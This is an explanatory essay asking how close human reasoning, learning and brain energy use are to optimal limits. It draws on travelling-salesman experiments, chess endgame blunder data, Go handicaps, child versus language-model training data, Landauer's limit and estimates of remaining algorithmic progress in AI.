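People can draw good routes for the travelling salesman problem by eye. *A model of human performance on the travelling salesperson problem* (MacGregor, Ormerod and Chronicle, 2000) reviews two experiments that MacGregor and Ormerod published in 1996. In the first, 45 people drew tours through 10 points, and on the six puzzles made for the experiment their tours averaged 3.8% longer than the shortest possible. In the second, 20 people drew tours through 20 points and averaged 6.3% longer than the shortest. Always going to the nearest unvisited point produced tours that averaged 6.0% longer than the shortest in the first experiment and 11.5% longer in the second. On every 10-point puzzle, at least one person found the shortest tour.

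People seem to use the outline of the points as a guide. In 449 of 455 tours, they visited the outermost points in order around the edge, as every shortest tour does, and only 11 tours crossed themselves. Those who did well on one puzzle were no more likely than others to do well on the next. This suggests they all relied on much the same visual process, with similar skill.

In 2006, Dry, Lee and colleagues tested larger puzzles in *Human Performance on Visually Presented Traveling Salesperson Problems*. Forty people each solved one puzzle at each of twelve sizes, from 10 to 120 points, with no time limit. Their tours got worse as the number of points increased, but beyond 70 points the excess over the estimated shortest tour levelled off at about 11%. The computer that made these estimates may have missed slightly shorter tours, so the true excess could be a little higher.

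The time people took rose roughly in proportion to the number of points, at about 1.7 seconds per point plus 6 seconds at the start. A puzzle with 120 points took about three and a half minutes. Some of that time was spent drawing, so Dry and colleagues timed five other people tracing finished tours. Subtracting the tracing time left about 1.1 seconds of thinking per point. If n is the number of points, growth proportional to n log n fits the times about as well, but n² fits much worse.

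There are about 10¹⁹⁶ possible tours through 120 points, so people don't check more than a tiny fraction of them. However, as the number of points increases, the brain's work may grow faster than the time people take, because a brain can process many points at once.

Whether 11% is close to the limit depends on the comparison. Visiting 100 scattered points in random order would make a tour more than six times as long as the shortest, so people avoid nearly all of that extra distance. But a delivery company whose routes were 11% too long would drive one unnecessary kilometre in every ten, and computers find tours within a small fraction of one per cent of the shortest, even with millions of points.

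### Chess endgames with known answers

Chess moves can be judged exactly when few pieces remain. Programs have worked backwards from final positions to build tables that list the result of perfect play from every position with at most six pieces, including the kings. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) used these tables in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* to check 24.6 million decisions by amateurs on an online chess server and 880,000 from international tournaments. They counted a move as a blunder if it turned a winning position into a draw or a loss, or a drawn position into a loss.

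A simple formula roughly describes how often people blunder. Suppose a fraction b of the legal moves are blunders, and a player is c times as likely to choose any given sound move as any given blunder. The chance of a blunder is then

b / (c − (c − 1)b).

The best fit is c ≈ 15 for the amateurs and c ≈ 100 for the tournament players. The table gives the blunder rates this formula implies.

| Share of legal moves that are blunders | Choosing at random | Amateurs | Tournament players |
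|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 6% | 1% |
| 90% | 90% | 38% | 8% |

Even a 1% blunder rate matters over a whole endgame, because a player who makes twenty such decisions has about an 18% chance of blundering at least once.

Haste partly explains the amateurs' mistakes, since many of their games gave each player only three minutes in total. In these games, blunders became much more common when a player had less than about ten seconds left, but above that, extra time made little difference. We can't tell from the data how the same people would do with an hour to think.

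Anderson and colleagues found that the danger of a chess position, meaning the share of legal moves that are blunders, affected the blunder rate more than the player's skill did. Raising that share by 20 percentage points increased blunders more than lowering the player's rating by 600 points, a gap at which the stronger player would be expected to score about 97%. In a few common positions, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones, even though the player had a forced win and nothing to gain from a risky move.

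### Go and the distance to perfect play

Nobody has a table of perfect play for full games of chess or Go. Comparing people with the best programs therefore gives only a minimum for how far people are from perfect play, since a perfect player must be at least as good as any program and might be much better.

In Go, the weaker player can start with extra stones on the board, and the number needed for an even contest measures the gap in skill. Professionals guessed how far they were from perfect play long before any program could challenge them. *Statistical measures of ideal pro strength* (BobMyers, 2005) quotes Bruce Wilcox's book *EZ-GO* as saying that most estimates placed God three ranks above the top professionals. One professional reportedly said that he would not bet his life on a game against God without a handicap of four stones. Amateur ranks are about one stone apart, so if the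 estimates used those ranks, the two guesses are similar.

Shin Jinseo, one of the strongest Go players in history, has since beaten the program KataGo with a two-stone head start. Go players were impressed that he needed only two stones, although KataGo had at most 20 seconds per move, which kept it from looking as far ahead as usual. The result is consistent with the old guesses that top players would need three or four stones against perfect play, but it can't confirm them. If a better program later gives him four stones and wins regularly, that will raise the minimum estimate of the gap between him and perfect play without setting a maximum.

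Handicaps are also an imperfect measure of this distance. Uberdude (2019), in *3 stones handicap against AI*, suggests that a program trained to provoke professionals' typical mistakes could give them more stones than a perfect player could. A perfect player giving a large handicap starts from a lost position, where every move loses against the best replies, and knowing this doesn't help it choose the move that a person is most likely to answer wrongly. If so, a professional might be four stones from perfect play but "6 stones from the Devil", as Uberdude calls such a program.

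### Testing the pattern

The experiments suggest that people do best at tasks for which evolution or long experience has prepared them, and worst at tasks that require looking many moves ahead. Our ancestors used sight and touch for hundreds of millions of years, but chess is a recent invention. *Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference* (2019) describes a similar contrast between perception, where most researchers consider people nearly optimal, and more deliberate judgment, where they do worse. For example, people guessing somebody's occupation from a description tend to ignore how common each occupation is.

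Human perception is further from optimal than its best-known successes suggest. Rahnev and Denison reviewed eight kinds of perceptual task and found that people fell short of the optimum in all of them. In one experiment on locating things by sight and sound, people trusted their eyes more than they should have. In other experiments, people did no better with two sources of information than with one. Rahnev and Denison suspect that such failures are underreported, because researchers who study how people combine information from different senses often expect to find optimal behaviour.

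Most perception experiments give people only two possible answers. Yeon and Rahnev (2020) ran four experiments with more than two, reported in *The suboptimality of perceptual decision making with multiple alternatives*. They concluded that most of the information from the senses was lost before people made their decision. People seldom choose between just two alternatives in ordinary life, so they may use their senses less efficiently there than in the laboratory.

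Evidence is mixed on whether experience brings people closer to the best possible answer. Children don't combine their senses optimally until they are about ten, and students did worse on questions about pharaohs than on more familiar subjects. But few people practise drawing travelling-salesman tours, and beginners already do fairly well. Acuña and Parada (2010) found in *People Efficiently Explore the Solution Space* that repetition and feedback improved people's tours, although too many attempts made them worse at telling good links from bad ones. Tournament chess players have practised for years and still make mistakes in endgames that textbooks cover at length.

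It is also unclear how much of the difficulty in chess comes from looking ahead. Anderson and colleagues trained a program to predict blunders, using a sample in which half the decisions were blunders. The program was right 73% of the time when given only the numbers of sound and unsound moves available, and 75% when also given the same information about the opponent's next move. With only the players' ratings, it was right 55% of the time. The number of ways to go wrong therefore seems to matter a great deal. But whether a move is a blunder can depend on what happens many moves later, so the difficulty of looking ahead could still be the underlying cause.

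Some of the difference between chess and tours comes from the scoring. One bad link may make a tour 1% longer, while one bad chess move can turn a winning position into a draw or a loss. Almost every tour that people drew through 100 points would fail if we marked tours simply as right or wrong, and chess players would look closer to perfect if we gave partial credit for moves that were nearly good enough.

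### What counts as optimal

Researchers can also make behaviour look optimal by choosing the standard after seeing the results. Suppose an observer has to decide whether some dots are moving left or right, and answers "right" only when the evidence for it is more than twice as strong as the evidence for "left". This policy is best if leftward movement is twice as common, or if both directions are equally common but wrongly answering "right" is twice as bad as wrongly answering "left". Rahnev and Denison cite a theorem that any way of making decisions is optimal under some prior beliefs.

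People see faint patterns as moving more slowly than they are. Some researchers explain this as sensible behaviour for a visual system that expects slow movement. The explanation is plausible because most objects around us are still or slow, but later experiments have cast doubt on it. Rahnev and Denison argue that researchers too often stop once they have found assumptions under which people are optimal, without testing those assumptions separately.

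The experiment on sight and touch avoids this problem, because Ernst and Banks measured each sense alone before predicting how people would combine the two. Griffiths and Tenenbaum took most of their assumptions from public records. But they also asked students how long they expected to stay on hold when telephoning a box office. Nobody knew the true distribution of waiting times, so they inferred from the answers what distribution the students must have had in mind. This method may show what people believe, but a distribution inferred from people's predictions can't be used to test whether those predictions are optimal.

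*Resource-rational analysis* defines the best way of thinking as the one that gives the best results after deducting for the time, memory and energy it uses. Someone who draws a tour 11% too long might be right to stop if finding a shorter one would take another hour. Summerfield and Li (2018) similarly argue that distortions in perception help the brain to code and process information efficiently. For instance, the eye may become most sensitive to differences close to what it has recently seen, but this can distort what it sees next.

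The objection is that the value placed on time can also be chosen to fit the behavior. Suppose a person's tour is 16% too long after one minute of work, 8% after two, 4% after three and 2% after four. Stopping after two minutes is optimal if a minute is worth between 4 and 8 percentage points of length, since the second minute saved 8 and the third would save only 4. Stopping after three is optimal if a minute is worth between 2 and 4. Any stopping point is optimal for some value of time, so the theory can't explain why people stop when they do until someone measures that value independently. An experimenter could pay people a set amount for shorter tours, charge them a set amount per minute, and check whether they stop when the theory predicts.

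Passing such a test would show only that people make the best use of a human brain, which has slow neurons and a small working memory. If a computer could run another billion steps in almost no time, it would be worth running them to remove most of the remaining 11%.

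## How efficiently people learn and brains use energy

We can also judge a mind by how much data and energy it uses. A child learns to talk from a tiny fraction of the words that a language model is trained on, and the whole brain runs on about 20 watts. But people can be more efficient than today's machines and still be far from the limit. To know how close they are, we would need to know the least data or energy that any learner could manage with.

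### The words a child hears

In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (2023), the psychologist Michael Frank estimates that children hear up to a million words a month when they are surrounded by talk, and about 100,000 when there is little. Developers measure a model's training text in tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks.

| Learner | Words or tokens |
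|---|---|
| Child of 5 who hears little talk | 6 million |
| Child of 5 who hears a lot | 60 million |
| Adult of 20 who hears little and doesn't read | 30 million |
| Adult of 20 who hears and reads a lot | 400 million |
| GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020 | 500 billion |
| An unnamed company's model, from a leak | 3.6 trillion |

A person who hears a million words a month would need 300,000 years to hear 3.6 trillion. That model was trained on about 9,000 times as many words as the well-read adult has encountered, and 600,000 times as many as the child who hears little. In the abstract of a 2025 talk, *Bridging the data gap between children and AI models*, Frank put the gap at three or four orders of magnitude at least, and sometimes six.

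### Models trained on a child's share

In BabyLM, a yearly contest that began in 2023, researchers train the best model they can on at most 10 million or 100 million words. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) review the results in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*. The main test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. The best model scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual people score about 90%. By the age of five, after hearing some 50 million words, children seem to handle grammar much as adults do.

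Models do much worse on constructions that children seldom hear. To turn "the dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, a speaker has to move the second "is". A learner who followed the simpler rule of moving the first one would say "is the dog that barking is hungry?" Small models tend to learn simple rules like this, based on word order. On a test of rare constructions, a model trained on 10 million words scored 65%, and it did hardly better than guessing on questions. Training on 50 million words didn't help with the questions.

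Models in the contest have one advantage, which is that they can go through the same text several times. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that the organisers now cap the total at a billion words, counting repeats, for models trained on 100 million words. In that round, some models scored close to a version of Meta's language model Llama with 70 billion adjustable numbers on BLiMP, but all fell short of people on a broader test of understanding. No new entry trained on 100 million words beat the overall score of the previous year's winning design.

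The organisers also found that models trained on so little data can't reliably learn a new task from a few examples in a prompt. They cite earlier work in which the internal mechanism for this formed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, roughly six to twelve times the number of words the well-read 20-year-old has encountered. Nearly all of this evidence is from English, but *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announces a fourth round that adds Dutch and Chinese.

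Children do better than current models with the same number of words, so the models' scores have not reached a limit even though they have nearly stopped rising. A learner can need far less text than these models do, but we can't determine the minimum from children's performance.

### What the word count leaves out

Children learn from more than words. One eye sends the brain roughly ten million bits a second, which adds up to about 800 trillion bits by the age of five, assuming twelve waking hours a day. That is about seven times the raw text of 3.6 trillion tokens. But most of what we see is repetitive, and children born blind still learn to talk, so sight can't account for the whole gap.

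Children also talk with people who answer them, often about things they can both see. The Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Brains over Bots* describes a framework in which how children learn matters more than how much they hear. So far it has been hard to give models the same benefit. In the third BabyLM contest, some models learned from a larger model that corrected or scored their writing, and they generally did worse than models trained on 100 million words without this feedback.

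Evolution gives people a head start, which Chollet's ratio would count as prior knowledge. The size of this head start is hard to judge. The human genome has about three billion letters, each carrying at most two bits, so it can hold no more than 750 megabytes, and much of that has nothing to do with the brain. Evolution can't have passed on a vast store of facts this way, but a few well-chosen assumptions, such as that the world contains solid objects and people with intentions, could greatly reduce how much experience a child needs. A language model, by contrast, usually starts from random numbers.

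Comparing word counts is unfair to models, though, because they learn much more than a child does. They learn chemistry, law, programming and dozens of languages from the same trillions of tokens. Frank adds that researchers give children simple tasks with plenty of help and give models hard reasoning problems. He still expects a gap after fairer tests, since adults can pass most of the tests given to models despite having encountered far less language.

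### Learning an unfamiliar game

After all that reading, a model can now learn some new tasks from as little experience as a person needs. The best evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games from the foundation that runs Chollet's ARC tests. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the rules in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a list of permitted actions, but no instructions or stated goal. The score compares the number of actions the player takes on each level with the number people needed the first time they played.

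The best verified score on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.51% in March 2026 and 7.78% in July. By September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model had scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9% when the software around it also preserved its earlier reasoning. On 96% of levels, it used fewer actions than the median person tested. It often turned a game into a set of logical rules and invented a shorthand for planning its moves.

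In the results released on 4 December, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with its reasoning preserved and 70.3% without, while Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score in the standard setup, 81.2% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). A perfect score means matching the human baseline on every level, so it doesn't measure how far a player exceeds the baseline.

These results remove one of people's clearest advantages, at least in games of this kind. Models are still not efficient learners over their whole training, because they acquired the skill of learning quickly from an enormous amount of text, though people also bring years of experience to the games. Learning quickly in the games also took a lot of computing. The 99.9% run cost nearly $19,000, much of it for reasoning between moves. Another result from the same competition is more direct evidence about data efficiency, because the model was trained from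 scratch. It had only 76 million adjustable numbers and scored 35.69% on the public version of the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

### What a true limit on data looks like

For some questions, mathematicians can prove how much data any learner needs. Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads with probability ½ + ε, and we have to say which. In n tosses, a fair coin gives n/2 heads on average and the biased one gives εn more. Chance typically moves either total up or down by about √n/2. The difference stands out only when εn is large compared with √n/2, so the number of tosses must be on the order of

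n ≈ 1/ε².

If the biased coin lands heads 51% of the time, ε is 0.01 and the formula gives 10,000 tosses. The fair coin then averages 5,000 heads and the biased coin 5,100, with a typical variation of 50. Someone who calls a coin biased when it lands heads more than 5,050 times will be wrong about 16% of the time. With 40,000 tosses and a cutoff again halfway between the averages, the error falls to about 2%. Halving the bias to half a percentage point would quadruple the number of tosses needed.

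This limit applies to any observer, however clever. The tosses are independent, so the number of heads contains all the evidence and the order of the tosses adds none. Each toss of the 51% coin supplies about 0.0003 bits of evidence on average. Like the proof for sorting, the proof compares the information the learner needs with the most that each observation can provide.

The coin problem has a limit because it lists the possibilities in advance. If there are 1,000 possible rules and each example gives a yes or no, a learner needs at least ten examples in the worst case, because each can at best halve the list. Someone who already knows that only eight of the rules are plausible needs three, and someone who knows the rule needs none. "General learning" comes with no list of possible rules and no agreed starting knowledge, so its minimum cannot be calculated. If every rule were possible,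 as in the no-free-lunch theorems, a learner could not use the examples seen so far to predict the next one.

We can at least roughly estimate how efficiently people learn a language. Francis Mollica and Steven Piantadosi estimated in 2019 that an adult English speaker has stored about 12.5 million bits of information about the language, most of it about what words mean. Allowing for its predictability, ordinary text carries perhaps six bits per word, so a learner that wasted nothing would need at least two million words. People hear or read between 30 million and 400 million words by the age of 20, which would be 15 to 200 times the minimum.

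The real minimum must be higher than two million, since much of the information in a sentence is about its subject, such as dinner or the weather, rather than about English. But it could be lower for a learner that gets word meanings from its surroundings. The calculation is too rough to show that people are far from the limit, but it doesn't support the idea that they have reached it.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) give more practical reasons to doubt that human brains are close to the best possible learner in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*. People spend only a small part of their lives in focused study, and much of what they learn from is poor material. Individuals also vary a lot, which would be odd if all their brains were near the limit. Davidson and colleagues use a lifetime of human learning as a benchmark for AI training, but they treat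 it as a level that machines could pass.

### The least energy needed to erase a bit

Physics limits how efficiently computation can use energy. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing information must release heat. A box divided by a partition can store one bit using a single gas molecule, which is in the left half for 0 and the right half for 1. To erase the bit, we must get the molecule into the left half without knowing where it started. We can do this by removing the partition and slowly pushing a piston from the right to the middle of the box.

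The molecule keeps hitting the piston, and the average push against it is kT/V for each unit of area, where V is the space left, T the absolute temperature and k Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per degree. Adding up the work as V falls to half its original size gives

kT ln 2.

At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, erasing one bit takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A brain using 20 watts could therefore erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second.

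The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith made the most thorough estimate of the brain's computation in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). A brain has about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and each passes on 0.1 to 1 signals a second. If each signal takes 1 to 100 arithmetic operations, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. Carlsmith thought that 10¹⁵ operations a second was more likely than not to be enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software.

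The middle figure is seven million times smaller than 7 × 10²¹, and the ends of the range are 70,000 and 700 million times smaller. But an operation usually erases more than one bit. Davidson and colleagues allow about ten for simple arithmetic on short numbers, which reduces the gap for the middle figure to a factor of about 700,000. If no other limit applied, a perfect machine could do the brain's work on about thirty millionths of a watt.

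The estimate also describes what a computer would need to match a brain, which may differ from what the brain actually does. Davidson and colleagues estimate that present chips perform about 10¹³ operations per joule. A brain performing 10¹⁵ operations a second on 20 watts would perform 5 × 10¹³ per joule, only five times as many, so the brain's advantage in energy efficiency is much less certain than its advantage in data efficiency.

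### Cannell's case that the gap is mostly an illusion

Jacob Cannell argues that Landauer's minimum is the wrong standard, because no useful computer could run at it. One reason is that a computer has to hold bits reliably, and heat can flip them at random. If an energy barrier E keeps a bit in place, the chance of a flip is about e^(−E/kT). For an error rate of one in 10¹⁵, E has to be about 34.5 kT, or 50 times the minimum.

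The other reason is that information has to travel along wiring from where the brain stores it to where the brain uses it. Cannell models a conventional wire as a chain of elements, each about a nanometre long, that each lose roughly the minimum energy when they pass a bit on. Sending one bit a tenth of a millimetre would then take about 100,000 times the minimum energy.

In round numbers, if 10¹⁴ signals cross synapses every second, the brain's 20 watts comes to about 70 million times Landauer's minimum per signal. Sending one reliable bit over a tenth of a millimetre takes 50 × 100,000, or five million, times the minimum. By that standard, the brain uses about 14 times the energy it needs, rather than 70 million times. Cannell concludes that the brain is close to the best that any conventional machine, meaning one that erases information as it computes, could do with the same power.

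He explains the slowness of neurons in the same way. A small energy budget is better used to run an enormous memory slowly than to run a small part of it fast.

### Replies to the energy argument

The result depends heavily on the two large factors, which are for signal distance and error rate. If the average signal travels a hundredth of a millimetre instead of a tenth, the gap grows from 14 to 140. The brain also doesn't seem to use the energy needed to limit errors to one in 10¹⁵, since many synapses fail to pass on a large share of the signals they receive. An error rate of one in a hundred needs only about seven times the minimum energy.

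A fixed minimum energy per nanometre isn't a law of nature either. A pulse of a thousand infrared photons contains about 10⁻¹⁶ joules, and after 50 kilometres of good optical fibre about a hundred of them are left, enough to detect. At Landauer's minimum for every nanometre, sending the signal that far would take about a billion times as much energy. Fibre would be hard to fit between neurons, and making and detecting the light takes energy too. Cannell's figure may be reasonable for ordinary tiny wires, but it doesn't apply to every possible machine.

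*Reversible* computers would keep enough information to run each step backwards. Those steps would erase nothing, so Landauer's limit wouldn't apply to them, but Cannell considers such computers almost impossibly difficult to build. The limit falls with temperature, but in a warm room even a perfect refrigerator uses as much energy as the colder computer saves. In deep space, at about three degrees above absolute zero, the limit would be a hundred times lower.

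Efficiency also varies with the task. In the half minute someone might take to multiply two three-digit numbers, their brain uses 600 joules, enough for a current chip to do about six quadrillion operations. Much of that energy goes to seeing, breathing and sitting upright, but even counting only the share plausibly spent on the multiplication, the brain is inefficient at arithmetic. At best, Cannell's argument is about how little energy the brain uses to send and combine signals.

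A machine can be more capable than a person even if it uses energy less efficiently. A large power station produces a billion watts, enough for 50 million brains. A computer that used a thousand times as much energy as a brain for the same work could still do the work of 50,000 brains with that power.

Cannell accepts that machines can surpass people, but he disputes Yudkowsky's picture of an AI that rapidly makes itself many orders of magnitude more capable on the hardware it already has. He argues that more chips take time to make and buy, and that if chips are also approaching their physical limits, a new design can't quickly provide the gain. His argument is about speed, since people or AI systems could build more chips and power stations given enough time.

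Being near Landauer's limit also wouldn't show that the brain uses an efficient algorithm, because the limit sets the minimum energy for erasing each bit, not the number of bits a task requires. Ranking a million items by comparing every pair would take about 26,000 times as much energy as merge sort, even on a machine that used the minimum energy for every comparison. Cannell believes that the brain's way of learning is close to the best too, but he needs separate evidence for that.

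## How much room is left in AI software

If thinking requires some minimum amount of computing, AI developers should run into that limit eventually. Each year they find ways to train an equally capable model with less computing, and these reductions can't go on forever. If they were already getting smaller, that would be some evidence that the limit is near.

### How to measure algorithmic progress

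*Algorithmic progress* is the fall over time in the computing needed to reach a fixed level of AI performance. Measuring it over several years requires a common scale of ability, because a test hard enough for the newest models can't measure old ones, which all score close to zero. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) built such a scale from 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 tests. It gave each model a number for its ability and each test a number for its difficulty, chosen to reproduce the scores as closely as possible.

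They then assumed that a model's ability, C, depends on the number of operations used to train it, F, in this way:

C = k ln F + b.

Here k is the benefit of extra computing and b is the quality of the software. To find k, they compared Llama models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way, in each of three generations. The average k was 0.168, so ten times the computing adds about 0.39 to C. Among the leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. The computing needed to reach the same ability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

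The answer depends heavily on k. The second generation of Llama gives a factor of four a year, the third gives twenty, and the full range runs from no progress to fiftyfold. Other methods can be even less accurate. An essay published by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, describes one that compares when different models reached the same level of performance. GPT-5 came out about a month after a rival, Grok 4, and performed about as well with a fifth of the computing power for training. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year. The essay's best guess is about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between two and fifty.

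Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were ahead of every other model at the time, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. According to a Chinese news report on his article, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan thinks a developer might stay in the lead without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in any single training run. He still calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because developers also need it for experiments and for producing training data.

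### Better data and gains that need scale

According to the Epoch AI essay, much of this progress may not come from new algorithms. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, but their designs don't look different enough to account for that.

Better data is one explanation. Developers now filter their text carefully and use large models to write training material for smaller ones. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the abilities of the larger model it was trained to imitate and needed only 3% of the computing, not counting the computing used to train the larger model. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) separated the effects of data and training methods. They took one published training method and one published text collection from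 each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on different combinations. Over those years, better text reduced the computing needed by a factor of 12 and better methods by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 1.9-fold a year, well below sixfold. But they tested only small models, using methods and text that developers had made public.

A better textbook helps a student without changing how the student learns. So gains from better training text are weak evidence of how close a learning algorithm is to its limit.

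The other explanation is that some improvements bring large gains only at large scale. The essay cites an experiment comparing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. At 10¹⁵ operations, the transformer needed 6.3 times less computing for the same result. At 3 × 10¹⁶, it needed 26 times less, and extending the trend to 10²³ gives a factor of more than 20,000. Most of the total gain in that study came from two changes, the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Under this explanation, measured progress could continue for years after a discovery simply because developers kept training larger models.

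The figure of 20,000 comes from extrapolating the results across five orders of magnitude that nobody tested. The explanation also doesn't fit the most recent year the essay covers, when models improved although training compute hardly grew. Improved data probably explains that year better.

### A curve that does approach a floor

One measure of AI progress, a language model's *loss*, has a definite lower limit. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token of a text. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in seven would have a loss of ln 7, or about 1.95.

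Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained several hundred models and fitted this formula to their losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L is the loss, N is the number of adjustable numbers in the model, and D is the number of tokens it reads in training. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited text. A and B set the size of these terms, while α and β determine how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

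For a model with 70 billion adjustable numbers trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163 = 1.937. Making both the model and the training data ten times larger takes about a hundred times as much computation and lowers the loss to 1.814, which halves the distance to the floor of 1.69. Halving it again takes roughly another factor of a hundred.

This fit describes one way of training on one collection of text, and developers have since changed both. The curve shows how returns diminish when the method stays the same, but a better method can move the whole curve.

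The floor on loss reflects how unpredictable text is, not a limit on ability. Nobody, however clever, can be sure which word comes after "my sister's name is". A model whose loss is close to the floor may still have much ability to gain. Suppose a proof of 1,000 tokens depends on one clever step, and a better model raises the probability of the right token there from 1% to 99%. This lowers the average loss on the proof by less than 0.005, although the better model nearly always finds a step that the earlier one nearly always missed.

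Predicting text very well may require more than human ability. For example, a person can multiply two large primes and write down the product followed by the primes, but a model has to factorise the product to predict the primes.

Loss also misses the gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for good results. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later model o3. The two had about the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o3 scored 149 on an index that combines many tests. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that developers agree on common limits based partly on loss, though *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) notes that he lists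 an "unknown floor" among the difficulties.

### Signs of slowing

For a few years, the loss of the leading models did seem to level off. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. At Anthropic, three successive models released between June 2024 and February 2025 all had a loss of 0.279. (Each company uses its own test text, so these figures can't be compared with each other or with the 2022 floor.)

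Then loss began to fall much faster. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's loss figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast. Anthropic's loss had fallen to 0.250 by April 2026 and, in an unreleased model, to 0.225 by November.

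The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that its test text is small. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, gives another explanation, arguing that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied the accumulated research all at once. If so, the flat stretch came from trouble at one company and was not a sign that algorithms were nearing a limit on their efficiency.

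Ability never levelled off in the same way. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index of many tests began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that three of four measures of ability had accelerated. These gains came from more computing as well as better software, so they don't measure algorithmic progress alone, but they show no sign that improvements are running out.

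### An estimate of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude

Nobody has derived a limit for AI software, so the most detailed estimate of the room left uses human learning as a yardstick. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Forethought, 2025) estimates how much further the software of the first AI that can do all AI research could improve with the chips unchanged.

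Davidson and Houlden guess that training this AI will take 10²⁸ operations. A person's learning takes about 10²⁴, assuming the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for 30 years. The AI would then be four orders of magnitude less efficient than a person. They allow for a gap of two to six orders of magnitude because both figures are uncertain.

They then list ways in which a learner could do better than a person.

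| Source of improvement | Guessed gain, as a factor |
|---|---|
| Much more experience for a brain of that size | 10 to 100,000 |
| A larger share of time spent on relevant material | 3 to 10 |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 |
| Combining and extending the best of human variation | 3 to 10 |
| Better learning rules than evolution found | 3 to 30 |
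| Better coordination than language allows | 3 to 10 |

These factors multiply to between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden lower the top figure to 10, partly because some of the gains may overlap. Adding the gap between the AI and a person gives 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

The largest item depends on a rule, implied by the work of Hoffmann and colleagues, that a language model should be trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. If each of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses counts as a parameter, a person should take in 2 × 10¹⁵ pieces of experience. Davidson and Houlden count one piece a second for 30 years, or about 10⁹, which is two million times fewer than the rule requires. But a second of seeing and hearing contains far more than a token, and they accept that the best ratio for a brain may be completely different.

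Only three rows of the table (physical constraints, human variation and learning rules) are about the brain's algorithm, so they bear most directly on whether human thinking is near a limit. Together they give a factor of between 27 and 30,000. Every row's low guess is at least 3, so the total was bound to come out well above 1, although nobody has shown that any of these gains is achievable. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that estimating the distance to the limit involves a fair amount of guesswork. They also note that the biggest improvement on record is much smaller, a hundredfold fall over three years in the computing needed to match GPT-2.

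The gains beyond human learning are supposed to provide more ability from the same amount of computing. The estimate therefore doesn't imply that someone could train an AI as capable as a person with 10¹⁴ operations, which one current chip can perform in a fraction of a second.

At a steady sixfold improvement a year, 6 orders of magnitude would take about 8 years and 16 would take about 21. Davidson and Houlden convert the same range to 6 to 16 years because they use a rate of tenfold a year, which includes growth in computing.

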